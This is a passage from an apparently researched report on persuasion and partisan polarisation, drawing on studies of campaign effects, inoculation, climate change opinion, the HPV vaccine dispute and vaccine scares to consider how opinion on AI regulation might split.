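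The messenger also mattered. Participants tended to agree with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts with varied values appeared on both sides, the groups' views moved closer together. Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology could become the subject of a public fight, as nuclear power had, but that never happened, and most people continued to know little about the technology. The experiments showed how opinion could have split, but they could not show whether anyone would start the argument.

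### How quickly persuasion fades in campaigns

Election campaigns provide a harder test than experiments on paid volunteers. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise where and when his television advertisements ran at the start of his 2006 re-election campaign. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that a heavy week of advertising raised his support by roughly five percentage points, but almost all of the gain had gone a week or so later.

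Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and ran nine more for *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. Researchers sometimes found that early contact had persuaded voters when they measured the effect straight away, but it had faded by election day. Contact close to the election had no detectable effect.

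However, they did find meaningful effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. A question about AI on which the parties have no clear position is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so the finding of zero effect should not be applied to it.

Longer arguments may also last better than advertisements. For *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked several thousand people to read newspaper opinion pieces. Roughly half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and most of that half remained after a month. Attention probably explains part of the difference from the Texas result, since the researchers asked people to read the pieces, while most viewers see advertisements without choosing to.

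Broockman and Kalla later offered another reason why effects are often small. For *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023), they tested statements about both candidates in the 2020 presidential election. Statements about Joe Biden changed people's views more than statements about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew a lot about. Information persuades people more when they know little about its subject. This should make undecided people easier to persuade on AI, but also easier for the next campaign to persuade.

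### When people have already heard the message

An experiment can only measure what a message adds to everything its participants heard before. Political scientists call this problem pretreatment. Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk warned about it in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined* (2007). If participants have already heard a message in the news, the control group has had the treatment too, and the groups will differ little even if the message worked when they first heard it.

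By mid-2026, 76% of American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Suppose a message raises concern by 8 points in people who have never heard it, and all of that 76% have already heard it. If they kept the full effect, the average effect in an experiment would be only 0.24 × 8, or about 2 points. If half the effect had faded and the experiment restored it, the average would be 0.24 × 8 + 0.76 × 4, or about 5 points. If the effect had disappeared, the average would be the full 8. Pretreatment, or earlier exposure to the message, can therefore hide only effects that last. An advocate who tests a message, finds nothing and blames pretreatment is also claiming that earlier versions of the message had a lasting effect.

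People can hear about AI without hearing a particular argument about it. Pretreatment is most plausible for the general claim that AI could be dangerous, because most Americans have an answer on that and nearly everyone had seen a runaway machine in a film before any advocate wrote to them. Pretreatment is much less plausible for the questions that left many people undecided, such as whether states or the federal government should take the lead. An experiment on those questions comes closer to measuring the effect of a real first message.

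Researchers could look for pretreatment by checking whether a message has more effect on people who have heard little about AI. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because those people also use AI less and may differ in many other ways. People's reports of how much they have heard are also unstable, as Annenberg's panel showed. A better check would be to repeat an experiment from 2023 with the same wording and see whether the effect has shrunk.

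### Warning people in advance

Another way to protect an early message is to prepare people for the counterarguments. The social psychologist William McGuire developed this idea in the early 1960s and called it inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs that nobody argued about, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, and then attacked them. People who had read only supporting arguments became much less convinced. Those who had first read a weakened form of the attack, along with a rebuttal, kept more of their original belief.

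Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz, Seth Rosenthal and colleagues tested the method in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised people's estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of scientists who disagreed, almost the whole gain disappeared. A short warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about two-thirds. The study measured beliefs about what scientists think, which are easier to change than support for a policy.

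How long the protection lasts depends partly on whether people are reminded of it. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, compared Tetris with a game that teaches players to recognise the tricks of false news. When the researchers tested players at regular intervals, the game's effect lasted at least three months. Without regular testing, it was no longer detectable after two months, so the tests themselves seem to have worked as reminders. In five later experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Maertens and colleagues found that the effects of written and video warnings could last a month, that the game's effect faded sooner, and that booster sessions helped.

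Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham raised a more basic objection in 2023. They reanalysed experiments on games of this kind and found that players had become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, without getting better at telling true from false. If so, inoculating the public against one side's claims about AI might also make people doubt accurate warnings. The method also requires someone to know which argument is misleading. That is fairly clear for a fake petition, but much less so for a claim that safety rules would help China, where an AI company and a safety advocate could each sincerely accuse the other of propaganda.

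### When an early message does last

Most of the evidence for fading comes from experiments in which the researchers decided what people read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) pointed out that most research on framing measures opinion only once, and ran an experiment on health care policy over several sessions. Some participants could choose what to read between the first message and a later, opposing one. The first message shaped those participants' opinions, and they largely rejected the later one. They had chosen articles that agreed with the first message, and the effect was about as strong as when the researchers repeated that message several times.

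Motivation matters for the same reason. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman found that people who were motivated to form a strong opinion at the start tended to defend it against a later counter-argument. Evidence from conversations in which voters did much of the thinking themselves fits too. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and connect it with the experience of transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months, and support for a law against discrimination survived an opposing advertisement.

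These conditions poorly describe the people both sides most want to reach on AI. Someone unsure whether states or the federal government should regulate AI probably did not form an opinion when the subject last came up, and is unlikely to look for articles about it later. The effect of a single early advertisement on that person would probably wear off before a vote, and a later message from the other side would count for more. The early advantage should be greater among people who follow AI closely, but fewer of them are undecided.

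Repetition can make up for a lack of interest, but advocates and companies have to pay for it month after month. When a party leader takes up a position, news outlets repeat it for free, and supporters have a reason to keep holding it even if they have forgotten every argument for it.

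## Climate change: how party leaders sorted the undecided

Party leaders have already sorted the undecided on global warming, an issue on which many Americans once had no view and the parties barely differed. In 1981, only 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics. News coverage grew after the hot summer of 1988, but understanding came slowly. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) reports that 22% of Americans told Gallup in 1992 that they did not understand the issue at all. When Pew asked in 1997 what the greenhouse effect was, 38% failed to pick "environmental danger" from a list that also offered a new architectural style and a new advance in agriculture (Guber 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*).

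Gallup asked people in 1990, 2000 and 2010, in the same words, how much they personally worried about global warming. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents gave almost identical answers. By 2010 global warming divided the parties more than any other national problem on Gallup's list, including health care, unemployment and illegal immigration. Guber also combined each person's worry about six environmental problems into a score from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, about 2 points in 2000 and about 4.5 points in 2010.

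The gap kept growing after that. The 2001 and 2026 figures below come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), and Guber gives the other two years.

| Gallup question, American adults | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
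| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Between 1998 and 2008 the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the first question widened by 36 points, 30 of them because Democrats became more convinced. After 2008 Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. A good explanation has to account for both changes.

### Manufactured doubt

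One explanation is that industry and its allies created doubt on purpose. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this case in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which follows a few prominent American physicists who disputed the evidence on problems such as acid rain, the ozone hole and second-hand smoke, and later on global warming. In their account, opponents of climate policy borrowed the tobacco industry's method. They only had to convince people that scientists were still arguing, not prove that the planet wasn't warming, because few voters will accept an expensive law to solve a problem that may not exist.

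The evidence that such a campaign existed is strong. *Climate Change Denial Skepticism*, a literature review published by the Social Science Research Council, traces it to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century. In 2008 the sociologist Riley Dunlap and two colleagues examined 141 English-language books that played down environmental problems and found that over 90% had links to conservative think tanks. During the 1990s opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, attacked climate science as well as the treaty's cost. By 2002 political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters.

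It is harder to show how much the campaign changed public opinion. Democrats saw much of the same news, yet they became more convinced of climate change while it was running, so the campaign alone can't explain why the public split by party. It could explain why Republicans didn't also become more convinced as the science grew firmer, but only if something led Republicans to trust the doubters and Democrats to ignore them.

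### Party leaders in the news

Politicians may have led undecided people to take sides on climate change. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against. In 1990 Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator, voted to strengthen the act again, and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman, cosponsored the bill. McConnell later led the Senate's opposition to limits on carbon pollution. Inhofe threw a snowball across the Senate floor in 2015 to mock reports of record warmth. By 2013 the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, which rates members' environmental votes out of 100.

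In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether such signals moved the public. They combined nearly 200 polls into one measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They used software to count the messages in the news each period, including those from party leaders, and checked which ones tracked scepticism. Scepticism rose and fell with party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats, and this was also true among Republican supporters.

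This claim is unusual because Democratic leaders were mostly urging people to take climate change seriously. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans took those messages as a sign that climate action was a Democratic cause. In an earlier study (2018), they found that Democrats appeared in American climate coverage more often than Republicans and took a more consistent position, while organised sceptics had a much smaller presence. A Republican who followed the news in those years would have heard about climate change largely from Democrats.

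The data can't fully establish this, because fourteen years contain only 56 quarters and Democratic leaders spoke most about climate change when they were trying to pass laws, as in 2009. Their opponents were also campaigning hardest then, and the country was in a recession. To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They concluded that people react to the other party's leaders as well as to their own. People who take such jobs tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, so the experiment is better evidence that the reaction exists than of how common it is.

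A narrower version of the argument blames *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary presented by the former Democratic vice president Al Gore. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, pointed out in *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) that the party gap in worry about global warming grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. But a major United Nations climate report, Gore's Nobel Peace Prize and a presidential election also came in those two years. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes a gap that kept widening long afterwards, so the film can explain at most a small part of it.

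Counting how often people appear in the news can also mislead, because a few confident speakers can outweigh many cautious ones. A reply to Merkley and Stecula in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* argued that a professional performer with a good storyline will beat a nervous scientist who adds caveats. And the doubters did not need much airtime if Republican politicians repeated their arguments. The two explanations are compatible if think tanks supplied the arguments and party leaders told voters which arguments belonged to their party. But they call for different remedies, because better information should help if the main problem is doubt, while the messenger has to change if it is party signals.

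### Weather, science and the press

*Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) compared political leaders' signals with other influences on Americans' concern about climate change, using a quarterly measure of concern built from 74 surveys taken between 2002 and 2013. The other influences were extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage and campaigning by advocates on both sides, and the analysis allowed for the state of the economy. Leaders' signals, advocacy, weather and the economy all affected concern. Media coverage did too, but it mostly followed leaders' signals and the economy. Giving the public scientific information had no effect.

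The result for weather is shaky. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) used nearly the same approach on data up to 2010 and found that extreme weather had no effect. If three more years of data can reverse the finding, neither version deserves much confidence. Democrats and Republicans also disagree about whether extreme weather has become more frequent in the United States. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 85% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans think it has, and Democrats are far more likely to think so in every region of the country.

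The finding about leaders held up in both studies, but it doesn't quite match Merkley and Stecula's. In the 2012 study, statements by Democrats in Congress raised public concern, while Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic messages were associated with more scepticism. Both could be true if Democratic leaders alarmed their own supporters and alienated Republicans, since worry and belief are different things. Researchers who agree that leaders matter have not settled what effect each party's leaders had.

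### A comparison with evolution

Political scientist Michael Tesler tested whether conservatives doubt climate science simply because they are less inclined to trust science. He compared climate change with evolution, which many conservatives also reject. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2017), he found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but made no difference to their doubts about evolution. Politicians constantly argue about climate change but rarely mention evolution, on which people probably take their views from church and family.

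The link between attention and doubt was missing among conservatives in the 1990s, before the parties had clearly separated on the issue. In a national experiment, Tesler found signs that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. The same change in Congress would not make them more likely to accept evolution. General distrust of science would not produce either pattern.

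### What happens when a party leader picks a side

Experiments on other subjects show how far people will follow their party. For *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal that was either generous or strict. Students who heard nothing about the parties judged it by its content, and liberals preferred the generous version. Students who learned which party supported the proposal took their own party's side whether it was generous or strict. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

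Cohen had invented the parties' positions, but *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, used real ones. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some Republicans that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. President Trump has since compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which gives his supporters a cue on AI.

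People do not simply follow their party when they have other information. In experiments published in 2011, John Bullock gave participants both detailed descriptions of health care policies and the parties' positions on them, and the details affected opinion at least as much as the party positions did. News coverage of Congress often gives more detail about who supports a bill than about what is in it, so voters may rely on party more than his participants did.

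Changing the messenger can work in the other direction. In Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland's *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, 1,850 people read an appeal that described climate change as a threat either to the environment or to national security. The researchers attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could have more effect when it was attributed to the military or to Republicans. This fits the party-cue explanation well, but the study measured reactions to one message, not whether they would last if another Republican disagreed.

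### Why attentive partisans divided first

Following the news closely moved Republicans further from the scientific view. Guber found that in 2010, Democrats who said they understood global warming well were far more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so were markedly less worried than other Republicans. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) found, in ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, that education and self-reported understanding went with more concern among Democrats and liberals, but with weaker increases or even decreases among Republicans and conservatives. Tesler's graphs in *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) also show a wider ideological gap among the better educated.

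Zaller's model explains the pattern, since only people who pay attention know what their party's leaders have said. A loyal Republican who hears little about politics may not know that Republicans are supposed to doubt climate change. The March 2026 Pew survey reported by Kennedy and Pula shows how this affects the undecided.

| American adults, 2026 | Human activity | Natural patterns | No solid evidence of warming | Not sure |
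|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, high school or less | 63% | 11% | 5% | 22% |
| Democrats, postgraduate degree | 90% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Republicans, high school or less | 20% | 29% | 25% | 26% |
| Republicans, postgraduate degree | 20% | 48% | 22% | 10% |

About a quarter of the least educated people in both parties are unsure what is causing warming or whether it is happening, compared with a much smaller share of the most educated. Educated Democrats are far more likely than other Democrats to blame human activity, and educated Republicans are far more likely than other Republicans to blame natural patterns. The gap between the parties in blaming human activity is 43 points among people with a high school education or less and 70 points among postgraduates. These figures compare different people rather than following the same people over time, and education is only a rough guide to who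 follows politics. But the pattern is what we would expect if attention to politics sorted the undecided by party.

Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans immediately before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto treaty (*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, 2000). The national totals hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away. This partisan division was greatest among the people who knew least about global warming.

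The 1997 debate was probably the kind of loud message that, in Zaller's model, moves the least attentive people most. The same reasoning explains why people who knew little followed Trump most readily in Barber and Pope's experiment. The researchers made sure everyone heard his position, which many of those people would have missed outside an experiment.

### Did the leaders cause the split?

Conservatives dislike taxes and regulation, so they might have turned against climate policy even without cues from party leaders. Gallup's 1990 question asked only about worry, and a conservative could worry about warming as long as nobody was proposing a law. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found evidence for this explanation in 2014. They had Americans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a possible solution. When the solution was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted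 the temperature estimate, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology.

Values therefore explain part of the divide, but comparison with other countries suggests that they don't explain its size and that sorting on the American scale is not inevitable. In a 2015 Pew survey that Guber describes, people on the left were more likely than people on the right to call climate change a major threat in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, so some gap seems to appear even where leaders are less divided. But Tesler found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both doubt among conservatives and belief among liberals. In Britain, the main parties broadly agreed on climate policy between 2006 and 2010, and the agreement weakened only later.

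Leaders were probably not following their voters at first, because Democrats and Republicans in Congress were already voting differently on environmental bills in the 1970s, long before their supporters disagreed about global warming. Voters also gave the subject little attention, and even in 2010 it came last among the eight environmental problems that Gallup asked about. The pressure on Republican politicians more likely came from businesses and conservative organisations.

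Gabriel Lenz studied the same question on other issues in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. He found that voters mostly chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies.

But once voters had taken sides, they limited what their leaders could do. When Mitt Romney, later the Republican presidential nominee, told a town hall in New Hampshire that he accepted the basic science of climate change, he was warned that this was "political suicide". A leader might have calmed the argument in 1995, but trying to do so in 2011 would have carried a much greater political risk.

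### Who has moved back

Republican concern about global warming has risen slightly before. In 2013, 40% of Republicans worried about it at least a fair amount, up from ten-year lows in 2010 and 2011, according to Gallup's *Republican Skepticism Toward Global Warming Eases* (2013). The increase didn't last. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal averaged 15% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 11% since. In March 2026 it fell to 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

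Despite the record low in worry, the share of Republicans in the same 2026 survey who think the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78% to 71% in a year, and the share who think the news underestimates it rose from 6% to 14%. Changes of that size among one party's supporters may be chance.

The share of Republicans who blame human activity for warming was 20% in 2016 and 21% in 2026, even though younger voters replaced older ones over that decade. Pew found in 2026 that 39% of Republicans under 30 held this view, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Either generational replacement is too slow to show up in the total yet, or young Republicans change their minds or leave the party as they get older.

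Independents have moved the most clearly. The share who worry a great deal about warming averaged 29% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 45% since. Sixty-six per cent now say that its effects have begun, much closer to the share of Democrats than of Republicans. They were presumably freer to change their minds because they had no party leader's position to defend.

Despite all this argument, 17% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they were not sure whether or why the Earth was warming, compared with 14% in 2016. In Gallup's telephone survey the same month, only 3% had no opinion on the cause, according to NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026). The questions differ, and Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which probably explains much of the gap.

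## Vaccines: how the way an issue enters politics shapes opinion

Vaccines come closer than climate change to a test of how an issue's entry into politics shapes opinion, because two similar vaccines reached American families by different routes. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B of the liver and HPV mainly of the cervix. In the 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all children. States added it to their school requirements, and hardly anyone objected. In 2006 the CDC recommended an HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12, and a political fight followed. Colgrove (2010), in *School Mandates for HPV Vaccination*, counted 41 states with bills to require it for school, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia had passed one by 2010.

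In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who worked on the nanotechnology experiments, blames the political division over the HPV vaccine on the way it was introduced. His argument has since become a standard warning about how an issue can turn partisan by accident.

### Kahan's argument

Kahan points out that almost nobody can check medical evidence personally, so people have to decide whom to trust, and they mostly choose experts who seem to share their values. This usually leads different groups to the same answer, because a conservative family's doctor and a liberal family's doctor agree about most vaccines. This trust stops producing agreement when a position on a risk becomes a badge of group membership, because people then judge the doctor by whether he or she takes their group's position.

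In Kahan's account, two commercial decisions by Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, gave the vaccine that kind of meaning. Merck first asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track review, which is only for treatments of serious disease. The disease in this case was cervical cancer, so the FDA approved the vaccine for females only, and the public first heard of it as a shot for young girls against a sexually transmitted infection. Merck then lobbied state legislatures to require it. Normally, public health boards add vaccines to the list required for school, using powers that legislatures gave them long ago, and few people notice.

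*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes the lobbying in more detail. Merck alarmed religious conservatives by paying for a campaign by Women in Government, a group that supported sex education and opposed restrictions on abortion. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the conservative Texas governor, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. Reporters discovered the contributions to Perry, then the payments to Women in Government. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone got a shot under it, and Merck stopped lobbying.

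Merck was in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was developing a rival vaccine. Kahan argues that without the fast track, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls about three years later, and insurers and public programmes would have paid for them without any mandate. Parents would then have heard about HPV vaccination from their children's doctors rather than from news about a political fight. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine if states didn't make it compulsory. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course of HPV shots, while around 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

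Waiting would have meant that some girls caught the virus in those three years. Kahan and Landrum leave open whether any of Merck's decisions were necessary to protect public health.

### Experiments on the HPV dispute

In a 2010 experiment on the HPV vaccine by Kahan and four colleagues, people who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with more egalitarian and collective values tended to think the opposite. Balanced information drove the two groups further apart, as it had with nanotechnology. The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional experts whose values participants could guess. When each expert took the side participants would expect given those values, the groups moved apart. When the experts swapped sides, the disagreement disappeared. The experts who swapped sides were unexpected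 messengers, meaning people who argue against the position the audience expects from their side.

News of a dispute can reduce support even when it gives no reasons for the opposition. In *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010) asked 598 American adults in the summer of 2009 to read one of two short news reports about a proposed school requirement for the vaccine. One described politicians and medical experts as supporting the requirement, and the other described them as divided. Support for the requirement was 37.3% among people who read about agreement and 22.8% among those who read about controversy. The two groups did not differ in their support for vaccines in general.

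The 14.5-point gap is large for such a small change of wording, but it supports only part of Kahan's argument. Gollust and colleagues measured how far support fell overall, not whether groups split. They also counted people who neither supported nor opposed the requirement as not supporting it, so some of the drop may be people moving to a middle answer. The report of controversy they gave participants described doctors as divided, and a reader who knows little about a vaccine has good reason to be more careful when doctors disagree. They measured opinion only once, right after people read the report, so the effect may not have lasted. Only 50 participants were young women who could still get the vaccine or parents of daughters who could, too few to show whether the controversy changed anyone's plans.

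### Other explanations for the difference

The gap between 90% and 33% reflects different laws as well as different opinions. States required children to get the hepatitis B vaccine before starting school, but most did not require the HPV vaccine. The 33% also counts only girls who had finished a course of several shots.

Another explanation is that a mandate made less sense for HPV, because pupils do not catch it from each other in class. American policy makers and paediatricians raised this objection in interviews reviewed in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*. Critics also objected to the vaccine's cost and safety and to the morality of a mandate, according to C.S. Mott Children's Hospital's *Majority of U.S. parents not in favor of state HPV vaccine mandates*. Kahan's research group replied in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*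 that people could have made the same objections to the hepatitis B vaccine. That is only partly true, because hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, and doctors now give the vaccine to infants, whose parents are unlikely to connect it with sex.

Denmark provides better support for Kahan. It began by offering the HPV vaccine free to 12-year-old girls through their family doctors, with no mandate. *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* (Suppli, Hansen and colleagues, 2018) reports that 92% of girls born in 2000 had at least one dose, and that promiscuity was not a subject of the Danish debate. So parents will accept a girls-only vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus in at least some circumstances. But Danes differ from Americans in many ways, and a comparison of two vaccines can't show which of Merck's decisions did the damage.

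### Vaccine scares in England, Denmark and Japan

Danish acceptance did not last. A frightening story can turn people against a vaccine without political parties being involved, as happened in England, Denmark and Japan. The table gives the share of children vaccinated in each country. The English figures are for the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine by a child's second birthday, and the others are for HPV vaccination of girls.

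| Country and vaccine | Before | Lowest | After recovery efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, MMR | 90.8% (1997–98) | 79.9% (2003–04) | 92.7% (2013–14) |
| Denmark, HPV | About 95% (2009–12) | 47% (2016) | 89% (2024) |
| Japan, HPV | 70–80% (before 2013) | Under 1% (within a year) | 39% (2024) |

The English scare began in February 1998, when *The Lancet* published a paper on 12 children by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, and Wakefield suggested publicly that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Figures that a minister gave to the UK Parliament show that uptake fell gradually, not in the sudden collapse that many accounts describe. It had already slipped by about a point in the two years before the paper, then fell from 90.8% to 87.4% over three years and to 79.9% over the next three. These figures lag behind parents' decisions, because doctors offer the vaccine soon after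 a child's first birthday and statisticians count uptake at the second. Reporters kept returning to the subject, especially after December 2001, when the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had had the vaccine.

MMR uptake took about nine years to recover from its lowest point. The British government announced a record 92.3% in *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013), and This Is Lancashire reports a peak of 92.7% the following year. By then *The Lancet* had retracted Wakefield's paper, and the General Medical Council had struck him off the medical register for dishonesty, among other things.

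HPV vaccination in Denmark began to decline in mid-2013, according to Suppli and colleagues, after newspapers had started to run critical stories and doctors had reported more suspected side effects. People often blame the decline on *The Vaccinated Girls*, a television documentary from March 2015 about young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill, but the documentary only worsened it. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Danish news outlets mentioned the documentary 170 times by the end of April 2015, and that critical articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015.

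Suppli and colleagues also found that from July 2013, months with more news about the vaccine tended to have fewer vaccinations. The correlation was −0.52, so media coverage could account for only about a quarter of the month-to-month variation in vaccinations. Before July 2013, when the stories were about preventing cancer, they found no significant relationship.

HPV vaccine uptake fell most steeply in Japan. In March 2013 a leading newspaper, *Asahi Shimbun*, reported on a girl who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after HPV vaccination, and a campaign group for alleged victims formed the same month. In May the government's review committee found no safety problem, but in June the government stopped actively recommending the vaccine. Girls could still get it free, but uptake fell below 1% within a year. The committee concluded again in December that the vaccine had not caused the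 symptoms, but a media backlash kept the government from restoring the recommendation until 2022.

Investigators in Denmark and Japan found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the illnesses. The obvious difference between the two countries is how officials responded. Danish authorities kept recommending the vaccine, and uptake fell by half. Japanese authorities withdrew their recommendation, which parents could reasonably read as a sign of doubt, and uptake fell almost to zero. Two years after Japan restored the recommendation, uptake was still only about half its original level.

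Brazil offers a similar contrast within one country. In 2014 girls in the states of São Paulo and Acre reported fainting and leg problems after HPV vaccination. Specialists in São Paulo investigated promptly and found no link, and uptake was unaffected in the long run. In Acre the health ministry did not order an investigation until 2019, and uptake fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023. The two states differ in many other ways, so the delay may not explain all of the gap. Ellingson and colleagues also studied only countries where a scare had disrupted vaccination, leaving out Britain, where an HPV scare did not disrupt it, so their cases provide little evidence of how often a frightening story has any effect.

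### Whether uptake measures opinion

In Denmark, the health authorities, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association ran a campaign for the HPV vaccine from 2017 to 2019, featuring women who had had cervical cancer or its early signs. *Vaccination against HPV* reports that the share of parents in doubt about the vaccine fell from 38% to 14%, and the share who rejected it from 16% to 5%. In 2019, 36,560 girls were vaccinated, more than the 33,000 or so in a single year group, so some older girls were catching up. But half of the parents still in doubt worried about serious side effects. The campaign had no comparison group, so some of the recovery may have come from the story fading.

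Surveys in Britain also show that doubts outlasted the drop in uptake. In January 2019 the Royal Society for Public Health reported that 21% of 2,600 parents thought MMR caused unwanted side effects, a finding quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to childhood vaccination coverage statistics for England in 2018-19*. About 90% of English two-year-olds had received the vaccine at the time. Some of the parents surveyed may have meant a mild fever rather than autism, but many people with doubts still had their children vaccinated.

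Uptake can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to opinion. The Health Protection Report's *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026) puts MMR uptake at 87.9% for 2025–26, well below its peak. Uptake was 84.3% in the most deprived areas and 91.0% in the least deprived, a gap that may reflect difficulty getting appointments as much as beliefs about vaccines.

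### Unexpected messengers and COVID-19

COVID-19 let researchers test unexpected messengers for a vaccine that had already become partisan. In October 2021, 91% of American Democrats had been vaccinated, compared with 62% of Republicans. Donald Trump's government had paid to develop the vaccines and he had been vaccinated, but he did little to publicise his support after leaving office.

In *Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans*, Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either endorsements of the vaccine by Republican politicians, endorsements by Democratic politicians, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsements reported intentions to get vaccinated about 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic ones, and nearly 6% higher than those who saw neutral material. In a smaller experiment, *Effects of political versus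 expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed some of 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine. Those who watched it were 85% more likely, in relative terms, than the control group to say yes rather than no to vaccination. Robertson and colleagues found no significant effect from an expert who presented facts, but their sample was too small to rule out a substantial one.

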